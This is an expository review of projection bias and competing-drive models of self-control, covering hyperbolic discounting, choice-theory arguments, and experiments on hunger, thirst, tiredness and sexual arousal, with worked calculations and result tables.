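The experiments in *A devil on each shoulder* make it doubtful that deliberation always restrains appetite. In one, occupying smokers with a mental task weakened self-control in those who weren't craving a cigarette, as the model implies, but strengthened it in those who were. In another, hungry dieters who had the chance to deliberate chose more unhealthy snacks than those who had to choose at once. Perhaps hungry people use the extra time to think of reasons to eat. If so, the visceral state changes what deliberation aims at, which makes it more like an input to deliberation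 than a rival.

There is also a philosophical argument for two systems. Using willpower seems to require that a person most wants the snack and, at the same moment, most wants to resist it. In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, Sripada explains how this is possible by dividing motivation into a deliberative system and an emotional one, each with its own strongest desire. He argues that rival explanations can't account for the strongest forms of willpower. A partial reply is available from the effort model, in which the worker can want the apple more overall and still find it hard to choose. But this doesn't explain how someone could resist a desire that really is her strongest, if anyone ever does.

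The psychiatrist Ainslie explains inner conflict without drives. He holds that people and animals discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward's value falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Suppose a reward is worth its size divided by one plus the delay in days. If someone can have 6 units now or 10 tomorrow, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger 10/2 = 5, so she takes the smaller. Five days earlier, the smaller was worth 6/6 = 1 and the larger 10/7 = 1.43, so she planned to wait. Pigeons and rats reverse their preferences in the same way, and they can learn to use a device whose only effect is to stop them from changing their minds later.

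Such devices are of limited use in everyday life, so Ainslie proposes that people also bargain with their future selves. Suppose she faces the same choice four times, two days apart, and believes that whatever she does today she will do every time. Giving in every time is worth 6 + 2 + 1.2 + 0.86 = 10.06 to her now, and waiting every time is worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 + 1.25 = 10.42, so she has a reason to wait today. If she discounted at a constant rate, the smaller reward would be worth more than the larger one by the same proportion each time, and adding up the four choices would not change her decision.

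Loewenstein objected to the idea of bargaining between selves because nobody can punish a past self. The objection doesn't defeat this bargain, because a person who gives in immediately loses confidence that she will hold out next time. The bargain also takes less effort than a constant struggle. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2020) notes that most writers agree the effort of resisting temptation limits how much people can resist. But Ainslie's selves differ only in when they choose, and all of them value rewards by the same rule, so the shape of the discount curve doesn't explain why the smell of baking makes waiting harder.

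### Why preference reversals decide nothing

The thirsty woman's choice between water and crisps fitted both a single function and two drives. Adding more options and menus doesn't help to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose the foods are a snack, an apple and a cracker. They make four menus with at least two options, and a person might choose from them as follows.

| Menu | Choice when hungry | Choice when sated |
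| --- | --- | --- |
| Snack, apple | Snack | Apple |
| Snack, cracker | Snack | Cracker |
| Apple, cracker | Apple | Apple |
| Snack, apple, cracker | Snack | Apple |

A single function u(c, s) fits all her choices if each food's score in each state is the number of other foods she picks it over. When she is hungry, the snack scores 2, the apple 1 and the cracker 0. When she is sated, the apple scores 2, the cracker 1 and the snack 0. On every menu she takes the food with the highest score for her state. We can also start from any u(c, s) and call each state's ranking the goal of a separate drive.

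The method works for any finite number of foods and states, as long as her choices within each state are consistent, meaning that if she picks a food from a menu, she still picks it when any of the other foods are removed. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. A single ranking can explain someone's choices if, and only if, they meet it. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many rankings it takes to explain choices that don't.

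One of their examples is a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. His choices don't fit a single ranking of the dishes, but they do fit two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. This doesn't mean he has two drives. As the economist Amartya Sen suggested, he may be using the frog's legs to judge the quality of the other dishes, perhaps reasoning that a kitchen that serves them can be trusted to cook a steak well.

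Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options. Three foods can form four menus of two or more, and there are 24 possible ways to choose one food from each menu. Only 6 of these fit a single ranking. Two drives, each with its own ranking, can explain all 24 if a theorist can decide afterwards which drive was in control for each menu. So the theory of drives is as hard to refute as the single function, unless it specifies in advance when each drive takes over.

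The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is also a poor guide to the number of motives. If a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining his choices takes three rankings when there are eight slices, although he is only ranking them by size and being polite. One ranking is enough for a woman who orders the healthiest dish if it is healthy enough, and otherwise the tastiest, even though she seems to switch between two drives. It lists the healthy dishes first in order of health, then the others in order of taste. She does need two rankings if she gives up on health whenever the healthiest dish tastes too bad. She then orders soup when the choice is soup or pizza, but pizza when the menu also has kale, which is healthier than the soup but tastes too bad to her.

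Kalai and colleagues accept that their method is crude, and that an explanation is also more appealing when it is easy to say which ranking applies in which situation. A theory in which hunger switches the ranking does well by this standard, and so does a utility function with hunger as an input.

### Six tests

Choices made on the spot aren't enough to tell the accounts apart, so researchers also need to measure people's forecasts and how much they will pay to limit their own options. The table compares three hypotheses on six tests.

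| Test | One function, correctly foreseen | One function, with projection bias | Competing drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does she forecast her choices in another state accurately? | Yes | No, she errs towards her present tastes | Perhaps; Bernheim and Rangel's drug users do |
| Does feedback reduce the error? | There is no systematic error | Not in the basic model; if it does, her plans improve too | It may improve her forecasts, but she still gives in |
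| Does she pay for commitment despite an accurate forecast? | No | No | Yes |
| Does she pay to undo that commitment once hot? | She has none to undo | She has none to undo, but may pay to change a mistaken order | Yes |
| Are her choices consistent within a state? | Yes | Yes | Yes if one drive has full control, perhaps not if control depends on the menu |
| Does the state affect choices about unrelated goods? | Little under Loewenstein's tighter formula, any amount under the general one | The same | Little if the drive has a narrow goal, more if it also makes her impatient or selfish |

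Forecasts alone can only detect projection bias. An accurate forecast could come from a woman with a single utility function who knows herself, or from an addict who knows that a cue will overpower him. Feedback is more informative, if researchers look at plans as well as forecasts. If a woman's only problem was that she underestimated how much she would want the snack, then once she learns this she will order it and enjoy it. If a separate drive is responsible, she will learn to expect that she will eat the snack but still wish that she would eat the apple.

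Consistency and spillover are weaker tests, because all three hypotheses can fit several results. For example, Loewenstein expects people who are hungry, in pain or craving a drug to become more selfish. A drive that shuts out everything except its own goal would explain this, but so would a general utility function in which hunger lowers the value of other people's welfare.

### Paying to have the snack removed

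Paying for commitment distinguishes the hypotheses better than anything else in the table. Suppose the office worker has just had lunch. At four o'clock she will be hungry, and the canteen will offer an apple and a snack. She predicts that she will take the snack, and is confident enough to bet on it, but she pays the canteen a dollar not to offer it.

A single function u(c, s) can't account for this. When she is hungry at four, she prefers the snack, so u(snack, hungry) is 10 and u(apple, hungry) is 6. If she uses the same function at noon to plan for four o'clock, removing the snack lowers her utility by 4, and she should refuse even if the canteen offers to do it for free. But she pays to have it removed, so at noon she ranks the apple above the snack for four o'clock, and at four she ranks them the other way round. Both rankings are of the same foods eaten in the same hungry state, and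 they differ only in when she makes them and how hungry she is at the time.

Projection bias can explain why she ranks the apple higher at noon. With α at 0.7, she values the snack at 4.4 for the hungry hour and the apple at 6. But then she would also expect to choose the apple, so she would have no reason to pay a dollar to remove the snack. Her bet on the snack counts against this explanation.

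*Temptation and Self-Control*, by Gul and Pesendorfer, explains such payments differently. In its theory, people care about which options are available as well as which one they choose. Someone choosing between a vegetarian dish and a hamburger for lunch might prefer a restaurant with no hamburgers, even if she would order the vegetarian dish in both places, because resisting the hamburger is unpleasant. Their later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), presents this as a model of a person whose preferences are consistent over time. For such a person, eating an apple is better when no snack is available. The office worker could be paying her dollar to avoid the effort of resisting the snack, with no disagreement between her selves about what to eat.

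Her behaviour at four helps to settle this. If she would have eaten the apple anyway, she has no reason to pay to bring the snack back. If she offers the canteen two dollars for it, she wants it more than the apple while she is hungry, though she wanted the opposite for the same hour when she was planning. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory also allows for people who give in, by giving them one ranking for planning and another for temptation, so for them it differs from the two-drive account mostly in wording. The lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* describe a 2017 laboratory experiment by Toussaert that used curiosity as the temptation and aimed to estimate how many people feel temptation and how many resist it.

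One loophole is harder to close. The worker may have learned from experience that she always takes the snack, without appreciating at noon how good it will taste at four. She would win her bet, but because of projection bias she would still pay to have the snack removed. An experimenter could test whether she also knows how strongly she will want the snack by asking her at noon to predict how much she will be willing to pay for it at four. But she might remember the amount from past days without appreciating how strong a desire it reflects. Asking her after dinner whether she was glad of the commitment wouldn't help, because she would be full again and might fail to appreciate how good the snack would have tasted at four.

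### Ruling out present bias

Present bias can produce the whole pattern without a drive. Suppose the snack gives her 10 units of pleasure at four but does 6 units of harm to her health later, while the apple gives her 6 units of pleasure and does no harm. She counts everything after the present at half its value. At four, the snack is worth 10 − ½ × 6 = 7 and the apple 6, so she takes the snack. At noon, the snack is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = 2 and the apple ½ × 6 = 3, so she prefers the apple. If she knows this about herself, she correctly predicts that she will take the snack, gives up as much as 1 unit at noon to have it removed, and gives up as much as 1 unit at four to get it back.

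Researchers can rule this out by using foods whose effects all arrive together. If the snack is as healthy as the apple, present bias gives her no reason to restrict herself. This test works for snacks but not for cigarettes or heroin, where most of the harm always comes later.

The experimenter can also tell the two accounts apart by changing how hungry she is at noon. If she is only present-biased, skipping lunch should not change what she will pay for commitment. If hunger has already switched on a drive for food, she may refuse to pay. Projection bias would also make her noon hunger affect what she will pay, so the experimenter still needs the bet to rule it out.

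A third test takes place at four, when she is hungry. She orders for the same time tomorrow, when she will be just as hungry. With present bias she orders the apple, because both foods are in the future, so their values are again 2 and 3. Projection bias doesn't change this order, because she is as hungry today as she will be tomorrow and so forecasts correctly. If she orders the snack, her hunger is influencing her in a way that neither bias explains. If she orders the apple, the drive account could still be right, because a drive may affect only food that she can have immediately. Loewenstein himself expects hungry people to choose between food tomorrow and food the day after much as sated people would.

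These tests treat present bias as a fixed trait, but it may vary with a person's state. Pennesi models a choice as a blend of a hot self, which cares only about the present, and a cold self, which discounts the future at a constant rate. This gives the usual formula for present bias, except that γ, the extra discount factor on the future, equals 1 − φ(θ), where φ(θ) is the hot self's share of the decision in state θ. For example, a person might have no present bias until a smell gives her hot self half the decision, which halves the weight she puts on the future.

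The hot self doesn't need to be so extreme. Suppose one self cuts a reward's value by 10% for each day of delay, the other cuts it by 50%, and each has equal weight in the decision. Together they value the reward at 70% of its immediate value after one day's delay and 53% after two. The reward loses 30% of its value on the first day and 24% of what remains on the second, so together they are most impatient about the immediate future, although neither self is present-biased.

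If a cue makes someone more impatient, that counts against a fixed present bias, but it doesn't show whether the cue activated a drive or changed an input. It would help to know what she becomes impatient for. Under Loewenstein's tighter formula, hunger makes her impatient only for food. In Pennesi's model, a cue arouses a self that is impatient for everything, so the smell of baking should also make her less willing to wait for money.

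## Experiments on hunger, thirst and tiredness

To measure projection bias, an experimenter has to vary how people feel when they choose and, separately, how they will feel when they get what they chose. Early experiments varied only the first. Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto offered people either a chocolate bar or the answers to a general knowledge quiz. People who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who had attempted it and become curious. Those who chose first apparently underestimated how curious they would be. But because both groups would be curious by the time they received their choice, the study couldn't show how much of that curiosity people had foreseen.

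### Snacks ordered a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen varied both how hungry people were likely to be when they chose a snack and how hungry they were likely to be when they received it. They offered employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and the university in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. Employees chose between fruit (apples or bananas) and junk food (crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars or Snickers). The researchers told them the day and whether the snack would arrive just after lunch, when most people are full, or at about half past four or five, when most are hungry. They also took the orders at one of these two times, which made four groups of 50.

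A week later the researchers came back and asked people what they wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier order. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of people who changed their minds.

| When ordering | When eating | Ordered junk food | Took junk food on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
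| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

Workers who expected to be hungry ordered more junk food than those who expected to be full, so they took their future hunger into account. But workers who were hungry when they ordered also chose more junk food than sated workers did for the same hour the following week. Since both groups were ordering for the same future conditions, at least one must have chosen badly.

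Loewenstein and colleagues treat the first and last rows as people's true tastes, since those workers ordered in the state in which they would eat. On that reading, hunger raises the share who want junk food by 52 points, from 26% to 78%. Among sated workers ordering for a time when they would be hungry, 56% chose junk food, which is 22 points too low, or 0.42 of the change. Among hungry workers ordering for a time when they would be sated, 42% chose it, which is 16 points too high, or 0.31 of the change.

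These numbers are only illustrative arithmetic, not estimates of α, the weight people put on their present tastes. α describes how much each person values a snack, while the experiment measured how many people picked one. The two match if hunger increases everyone's preference for junk food over fruit by the same amount, and if sated preferences are spread so evenly that each small increase would switch the same number of people from fruit to junk food. If many workers are nearly indifferent between the two, a small forecasting error could change many orders. The numbers are also rough. With 50 people in a group, a figure like 42% or 56% can easily be off by 7 points by chance, so 0.42 and 0.31 are not reliably different.

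Two mistakes in the literature make these figures easy to misread. Read and van Leeuwen give the sizes of the two gaps as 30 and 36 points, but those are the differences between what people ordered for a time when they would be hungry and what they ordered for a time when they would be full. They measure how far people adjusted, not how much of the change they missed. In their 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues swapped the two middle figures, so anyone who calculates from the draft will conclude that people missed 0.69 and 0.58 of the change, nearly twice the correct amount.

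Time of day is a weak stand-in for hunger. By five o'clock people are tired as well as hungry, and they may be used to having something sweet then. If tiredness made them want a Mars bar, the experiment would still show people projecting a passing state onto next week, but the state wouldn't be hunger.

### Were the matched groups right about themselves?

A bigger problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that most people in every group took junk food when the snacks arrived, including 70% of those who had been full both times. Of the 37 workers in that group who had ordered fruit, 62% switched to junk food, while hardly anyone switched the other way. These workers felt much the same as when they ordered, so hunger can't explain the switch.

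Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias. Someone who has just had lunch can correctly predict from her current appetite what she will want after lunch next week, but she orders fruit because she would like her later self to behave well. If this is right, the orders in the first and last rows partly reflect good intentions and shouldn't be treated as pure tastes.

The results look odd if we treat the choices on the day as people's true tastes. When workers ordered for an hour when they expected to be hungry, the share choosing junk food was 14 percentage points lower than on the day if they were hungry while ordering, and 32 points lower if they were sated. For an hour when they expected to be sated, the shortfalls were 40 and 44 points. Being hungry while ordering would therefore have made people better forecasters, because it pushed them towards the junk food that most people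 ended up choosing. People would also have overestimated the effect of hunger, whereas projection bias implies that they underestimate it. Averaged over the groups, expecting to be hungry raised orders for junk food from 34% to 67%, but actually being hungry raised the share taking it only from 76% to 90%. Part of the explanation is that a share can't rise much above 90%. The difference is smaller when measured in odds, with expected hunger multiplying the odds of choosing junk food by about 4 and real hunger by about 3.

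So the experiment doesn't show how large the error is, because it doesn't show what people truly wanted. Whatever they wanted, present hunger affected their orders for next week, and neither present bias nor any stable set of tastes explains that.

The switches are also evidence about whether a separate drive takes over. People didn't have to be hungry to abandon their plans, since the group that was never hungry changed the most. Seeing the snacks wasn't enough either, because people had already seen them when they ordered. The difference was that they could now eat them. A drive that responds only to food within reach would fit this, but so would ordinary present bias. The experimenters may also have encouraged some of the switching. Many people felt they should stick to their original order, but the experimenters told them they could have anything they liked and denied knowing what they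 had ordered.

Women ordered slightly less junk food than men in advance, though this difference could be due to chance. On the day, they took significantly more than men. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this pattern from a survey in which more women than men saw sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy.

### Bidding for snacks while hungry or full

A choice between an apple and a Mars bar shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (2014), Fisher and Rangel asked people for prices instead, to find out whether cold-to-hot and hot-to-cold errors are equally large. Fisher (2015) describes the experiment at length in his doctoral thesis.

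In one experiment, 101 students at Caltech came to the laboratory twice, three to five days apart and at the same time of day. Before each visit they either fasted for four hours or ate a large snack. On both days they bid between $0 and $4 to eat each of 50 snacks at the end of the second visit. They knew whether they would be hungry then, and that for 20 minutes they could eat only what they had bought. The researchers picked one bid at random and drew a random price. The student bought the snack at that price if the bid was at least as high, and otherwise kept the money. This rule makes it best to bid exactly what a snack is worth to you, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

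Students who were hungry and expected to be hungry bid 62 cents more per snack than students who were full and expected to be full. Students who were full on the first day but would be hungry on the second bid 19 cents less on the first day than on the second. Those who went from hungry to full bid 20 cents more on the first day. Each group therefore underestimated the effect of the change in hunger by just under a third.

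This design avoids both main objections to the Amsterdam experiment. Everyone came at the same hour, so time of day can't explain the results. Students who were in the same state on both days bid about the same both times, so here it is reasonable to assume that the matched groups knew what they wanted. Perhaps present bias plays less of a role when people weigh a snack against a few coins than when they weigh it against fruit.

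The two errors may be less alike than the estimates of 19 and 20 cents suggest, because each group had fewer than 30 people and each estimate has a standard error of 8 cents. One error could be 20 cents larger than the other, and a study of this size could easily miss the difference. Fisher adds that a few hours without food is a mild state, and that the errors might be unequal for addiction or sexual arousal.

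Fisher also estimated how the students' bids depended on their ratings of each snack's taste and health, both on scales from −2 to 2. Hunger raised the bid for a snack with neutral ratings from 62 cents to $1.07, and the value of each extra point of taste from 41 to 60 cents. Each extra point of health added only 5 to 7 cents, whether or not students were hungry. For students bidding for a state they weren't in, both the neutral-snack bid and the value of taste fell between the hungry and non-hungry figures.

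An equal rise in the value of every snack doesn't change which one a person likes best, so only the extra weight on taste should lead her to order the wrong one. Between two equally healthy snacks that are two points apart in taste, the tastier one is worth 82 cents more to a full student and $1.20 more to a hungry one. A person who misjudges this difference can end up with chocolate when she would rather have had an apple. Hungry students also rated the snacks as tastier, even when they were going to eat them on a full stomach.

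Fisher also reports that students whose ratings and weights changed more between visits had larger gaps. This adds little evidence, because he estimated the weights from the same bids he used to measure the gaps.

### An auction for cheese

de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers’ Food Preferences*, also object to setting hunger by time of day. (Another of their complaints about the Amsterdam study, that its choices were hypothetical, is mistaken, since the workers got their snacks.) They recruited 98 people in Spain who did the food shopping for their households, and dropped nine who weren't hungry at the start. Every session began at one o'clock, before lunch. The shoppers bid for four kinds of sheep's cheese in three rounds, then ate tortilla, squid and other tapas until they were full, and then bid in three more rounds. The winners received their cheese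 the next day, either before lunch or after it.

The shoppers bid less after eating. The average bid fell from €1.29 to €1.22 per 100 grams for cheese that would arrive before lunch, and from €1.15 to €1.00 for cheese that would arrive after lunch. De-Magistris and Gracia write that present hunger raised bids more for cheese due at a time when shoppers would be hungry, but the average bid fell more for the cheese due after lunch.

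One weakness is that all the hungry bids came first, so bids might have fallen because people were getting used to the auction. Bids had already dropped between the first and second rounds. But they barely changed between the second and third, fell after the meal, and then stayed roughly level, so the meal is the most likely cause of the later drop.

It is less clear that the delivery time worked as intended. Cheese keeps, and someone who receives it after lunch can eat it before dinner, so the delivery time doesn't determine how hungry people will be when they eat it. The bids for the two delivery times also came from different people, who may have liked cheese to different degrees. The convincing result is that the same shoppers offered less for tomorrow's cheese after they had eaten, since there is even less reason for present hunger to affect the price of a food that keeps.

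### How large is the error?

We can do the same calculation for all three experiments, taking the matched groups as correct. The cheese auction results deserve the least weight, for the reasons just given.

| Experiment | Effect of hunger when both states match | Missed by sated people choosing for a hungry time | Missed by hungry people choosing for a sated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snack orders | 52 points | 22 points (0.42) | 16 points (0.31) |
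| Fisher, bids for snacks | 62 US cents | 19 cents (0.31) | 20 cents (0.32) |
| de-Magistris and Gracia, bids for cheese | 29 euro cents | 7 cents (0.24) | 15 cents (0.52) |

The average of the two directions is between 0.3 and 0.4 in every row. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the individual figures are so noisy, but the averages suggest that people fail to foresee about a third of hunger's effect on them.

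An error of that size often doesn't lead to a wrong choice. With α at 0.7, the office worker choosing between a snack and an apple ordered wrongly both when full and when hungry. With α at 0.37, she would value the snack at about 7 if she ordered while full for a time when she would be hungry, and at about 5 if she ordered while hungry for a time when she would be full. The apple is worth 6 to her in both cases, so she would order correctly each time. Only people who like the two options almost equally would choose wrongly. This is consistent with the Amsterdam experiment, where present hunger changed roughly one order in five.

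Studies have also found that people sometimes overestimate how much their appetites will change. Read and van Leeuwen cite studies by Kahneman and Snell in which people expected to tire of a repeated food or piece of music much faster than they did. In a study by Read and Loewenstein, people asked for more variety in their future snacks than they wanted when the time came. Like noise, growing tired of a food therefore seems to be an exception to projection bias. Perhaps people understand hunger fairly well, because they have felt it every day of their lives, but understand boredom poorly.

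### Hungry shoppers

In *The Future Is Now* (2002), Gilbert, Gill and Wilson propose a mechanism that could produce projection bias. Someone who wonders whether she will enjoy spaghetti tomorrow first imagines eating spaghetti, at no particular time, and notices how she reacts. She then adjusts for the fact that the meal is tomorrow. The first step depends on how she feels now, and the second takes mental effort. In their laboratory study, people who could concentrate based their predictions on when they would eat the food, while people kept busy with another mental task based them on how hungry they were.

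If this is right, α should rise when people are distracted and fall when they have time to think, so an estimate from undistracted students in a laboratory won't apply to a parent shopping with two children. The workers in Amsterdam made the error even though they had no extra task to do, so distraction can't be the whole cause.

Gilbert and colleagues also gave some supermarket shoppers a muffin on the way in. According to the lecture notes *Predictably Misbehaving*, 34% of shoppers who ate a muffin bought food they hadn't planned to buy, compared with 51% of those who didn't. Hungry shoppers may have overestimated how much they would want later, but the notes give another possible explanation. Some people were buying food to eat later that day, and those who had just eaten a muffin were right to buy less because they would need less.

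De-Magistris and Gracia mention another result from the study that is harder to explain this way. Hunger increased the share of spending on unplanned food only among shoppers without a list. If hungry people simply needed more food that evening, they would presumably have bought more with a list too. But the study measured what shoppers bought, not whether they regretted it, so it can't show how much of the extra food was a mistake.

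Older evidence points the same way. In 1968 Nisbett and Kanouse found that hungry shoppers bought more than sated ones. A better-known paper on hungry shoppers, published by Tal and Wansink in 2013, should not be counted because *JAMA Internal Medicine* retracted it in 2018.

### Thirst and pretzels

Most of the research on thirst has been with children. Researchers ask children whether they would like pretzels or water, and most say pretzels. The researchers then let them eat pretzels until they are thirsty, and ask what they would like tomorrow. About 60% of thirsty children say water. After a drink they go back to wanting pretzels for tomorrow, which suggests they were not just sick of pretzels. Children of 13 do no better than children of 3 at predicting what they will want, though other kinds of planning improve a great deal over those years.

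Kramer and colleagues gave the test to adults and found much the same. After eating pretzels, only 21% of 33 adults said they would want pretzels the next day. In another group of 32, asked after a lecture without having eaten, 66% did. The comparison was weak because the groups were small, people were not randomly assigned to them, and one group answered in a laboratory and the other in a lecture hall.

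Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, repeated the test with 198 undergraduates, randomly assigned to eat pretzels or sit quietly for five minutes. Pretzels were the choice for tomorrow of 20% of the pretzel group and 21% of the other group. In a follow-up with 63 students after lectures, where nobody ate pretzels first, 32% chose them, about half the share Kramer and colleagues had found.

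The experiment found no effect of making people thirsty, but this is poor evidence that thirst has no effect. Most of these adults preferred water anyway, which left little room for thirst to make a difference. The pretzels also had only a weak effect on thirst. On a scale from 0 to 3, the students who had eaten them rated their thirst at 1.93 and the others at 1.73, a difference that could be chance, although the pretzel eaters drank about an ounce more water afterwards. And since the next day's break was imaginary, nobody had much reason to think hard about it.

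Mazachowsky and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that in both groups thirstier students were more likely to choose water for tomorrow. Of the students who mentioned thirst when explaining their choice, 5% picked pretzels, compared with 42% of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that current thirst drove choices, but they accept that it doesn't show that anyone's forecast was wrong. A student who is thirsty on campus every afternoon would be right to choose water for tomorrow. The students also explained their choices and rated their thirst after choosing, so some may have mentioned thirst because it was an easy reason to give. To test whether thirsty adults misjudge what they will want tomorrow, researchers would have to offer a snack that most adults prefer to water when they aren't thirsty, and then deliver what people chose the next day.

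### Judging other people

People also seem to use their own bodily state to judge how others feel. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people, either before or after hard exercise, to describe hikers who were lost without food or water. According to a summary by Mazachowsky and colleagues, those who had exercised mentioned the hikers' thirst more often and thought it would trouble the hikers more, but they were no more likely to mention hunger. If exercise had made people more sympathetic or talkative in general, they should have mentioned hunger more often as well.

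The hikers were imaginary, so there is no correct answer to how thirsty they were. The people who had exercised may have overestimated the hikers' thirst, or the people who hadn't may have underestimated it. Guesses can be checked in an experiment on ownership, although owning something isn't a visceral state. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave some people coffee mugs and asked how much money they would want for them. They asked others how much they would pay for one. Owners wanted $6.37 on average, and buyers offered $1.85. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would want $4.39.

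Owners and buyers each recognized that the other would differ from them, but underestimated by how much. The true difference was $4.52. Owners underestimated it by $2.08 (46%) and buyers by $1.98 (44%), somewhat larger shares than people missed when predicting their own future hunger. Judging someone else may involve the same error as judging oneself plus a further one, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

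People's tendency to project their own bodily states onto others seems to depend on who the other person is. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) found that people outside in the winter cold overestimated how much the cold bothered someone else, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without a drink overestimated someone else's thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. This fits the idea that people judge others by imagining themselves in their place, which they may not bother to do for someone they see as very different. It also means that projection makes judgments more accurate when both people are in the same cold.

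Tiredness matters in practice because managers who feel fresh decide how long exhausted people should work. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch had people do tedious work for pay and predict how willing other workers would be to continue. Participants' predictions were biased towards how they themselves felt at the time, so rested people overestimated tired people's willingness to go on. The researchers could check these predictions against the other workers' actual choices, which is a clear advantage over studies that used stories about hikers.

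### Judging one's past self

Loewenstein's sixth proposition was that people forget how strongly a state affected them, and so find their own past behaviour puzzling. Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006) tested this by asking people to explain things they had already done. People gave more weight to a bodily drive if they were feeling it while they explained. The behaviour was already over, so their present feeling must have affected the explanation. As with the hikers, this alone doesn't show which group was right. Loewenstein's view that the people who weren't feeling the drive were wrong is plausible, because someone who isn't tired has little to remind her of how tiredness affected her.

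Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people work out their past feelings much as they predict future ones, by starting from how they feel now and adjusting according to a theory of how people change. Such theories can distort memory, as when people who believe that everyone grows more conservative with age remember having been more liberal than they were. In another study they cite, the belief that menstruation causes great distress was a better predictor of the distress women remembered than the distress they had reported at the time.

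If so, forecasts should be worse than memories, because evidence sometimes corrects a memory. A man who likes to think he was a liberal in his youth may find a "vote Nixon" button in his desk drawer, but he has no such record of how hungry he will be on Thursday.

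## Experiments on sexual arousal, fear and pain

Researchers who study hunger can deliver the snack a person ordered and see whether she still wants it. An equivalent test with unprotected sex would be unethical, so experiments on sexual arousal ask people what they would do without observing what they actually do. Fear and pain are easier to study because people will agree to dance in front of their classmates or put a hand in ice water. The best test of a cold-to-hot gap would ask someone who is calm to predict what she will do in the hot state, then put her in that state and observe what she does. Few experiments have done all of this, but in one that did, students decided whether to tell their class a funny story in exchange for two dollars.

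### Answers from aroused men

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male undergraduates at Berkeley who knew that the study would involve masturbation. Each man took a laptop home and answered 33 questions in private. In the unaroused session, the screen showed only the questions. In the aroused session, it also showed erotic photographs and a scale on which he rated his arousal, and he could answer only while his rating was at least 75 out of 100.

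The researchers randomly assigned the men to three groups. Eleven answered once, while unaroused. Twelve answered while aroused and then, at least a day later, while unaroused. The other 12 answered while unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again. The main results compare the aroused and unaroused answers of the 24 men who gave both. Answers ran from 0 for "no" through 50 for "possibly" to 100 for "yes".

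| Group of questions | Example | Not aroused | Aroused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is attractive (20 questions) | Is a woman sexy when she is sweating? | 56 | 72 |
| | Could you enjoy sex with someone you hated? | 53 | 77 |
| What he would do to get sex (5 questions) | Take a date to a fancy restaurant | 55 | 70 |
| | Tell a woman he loved her | 30 | 51 |
| | Keep trying after she says no | 20 | 45 |
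| | Slip her a drug | 5 | 26 |
| Sexual risk (8 questions) | Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
| | Always use a condom with a new partner of unknown history | 88 | 69 |
| | Use a condom even if she might change her mind while he fetched it | 86 | 60 |

Arousal significantly raised answers on 16 of the 20 questions about attraction and on all five about getting sex. It had no significant effect on the average of the eight questions about risk (p = 0.82), because a high answer means caution on some of them and recklessness on others, so the changes cancelled out. On all four questions about condoms, the men's answers moved between 12 and 26 points towards not using one. Their answers to the other four moved by 10 points or less.

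Aroused men were just as sure as before that withdrawal can fail and that a friend can pass on a disease. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that arousal changes how much weight men give this general knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. This would fit a state-dependent utility function, in which arousal changes how much a man dislikes using a condom but not what he believes about pregnancy. However, Ariely and Loewenstein's review of earlier work includes studies in which sexual motivation distorted people's judgments of disease risk.

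### Which answers were forecasts?

A man who finds sweating unattractive when calm and attractive when aroused isn't wrong either time, because he is reporting his current tastes, which change with his state. The condom questions ask him both times to predict his behavior in the same situation, in which he would presumably be aroused. If he answers 86 when calm and 60 when aroused, at least one answer is a bad forecast.

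Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers are closer to what the men would really do, but they say they cannot know this without observing behaviour. Their guess is plausible, though even an aroused man answering alone on a laptop has no partner whose reaction he can see and no real risk of pregnancy to worry about.

Arousal may also have made the men more candid instead of changing what they wanted. Few people would be ashamed of choosing a good restaurant, but drugging a date is a serious crime, and a man might hide even a faint inclination towards it. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that if candour were the explanation, shameful answers should have risen most. The two shameful questions they name rose by 23 and 10 points, while a fairly innocuous one, about attraction to a 40-year-old woman, rose by 19. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that candour explains everything,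 but candour could still explain some of the 21-point rise for the drug, which is the kind of question where it would matter most.

Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raise the possibility that some of the aroused men stopped reading carefully and clicked at random, because they had to look at photographs, rate their arousal and answer questions while masturbating. On the questions where the researchers expected a rise, the average went from 36 to 53, close to what random clicking would produce. But the answers to individual questions count against this explanation. On eight questions where the unaroused average was already above 50, it rose by 11 to 24 points, and the aroused men still averaged 92 on the question about withdrawal. Random clicking would have pulled all of these averages towards 50.

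The men who answered three times provide a small test of whether experiencing arousal helps people predict its effects. Their unaroused answers after the aroused session did not differ significantly from those they had given before it. They may have forgotten how they felt, which would fit Loewenstein's proposition that people forget how strongly a state affected them, or they may not have thought it relevant. With only 12 men, though, the comparison would have missed a modest change.

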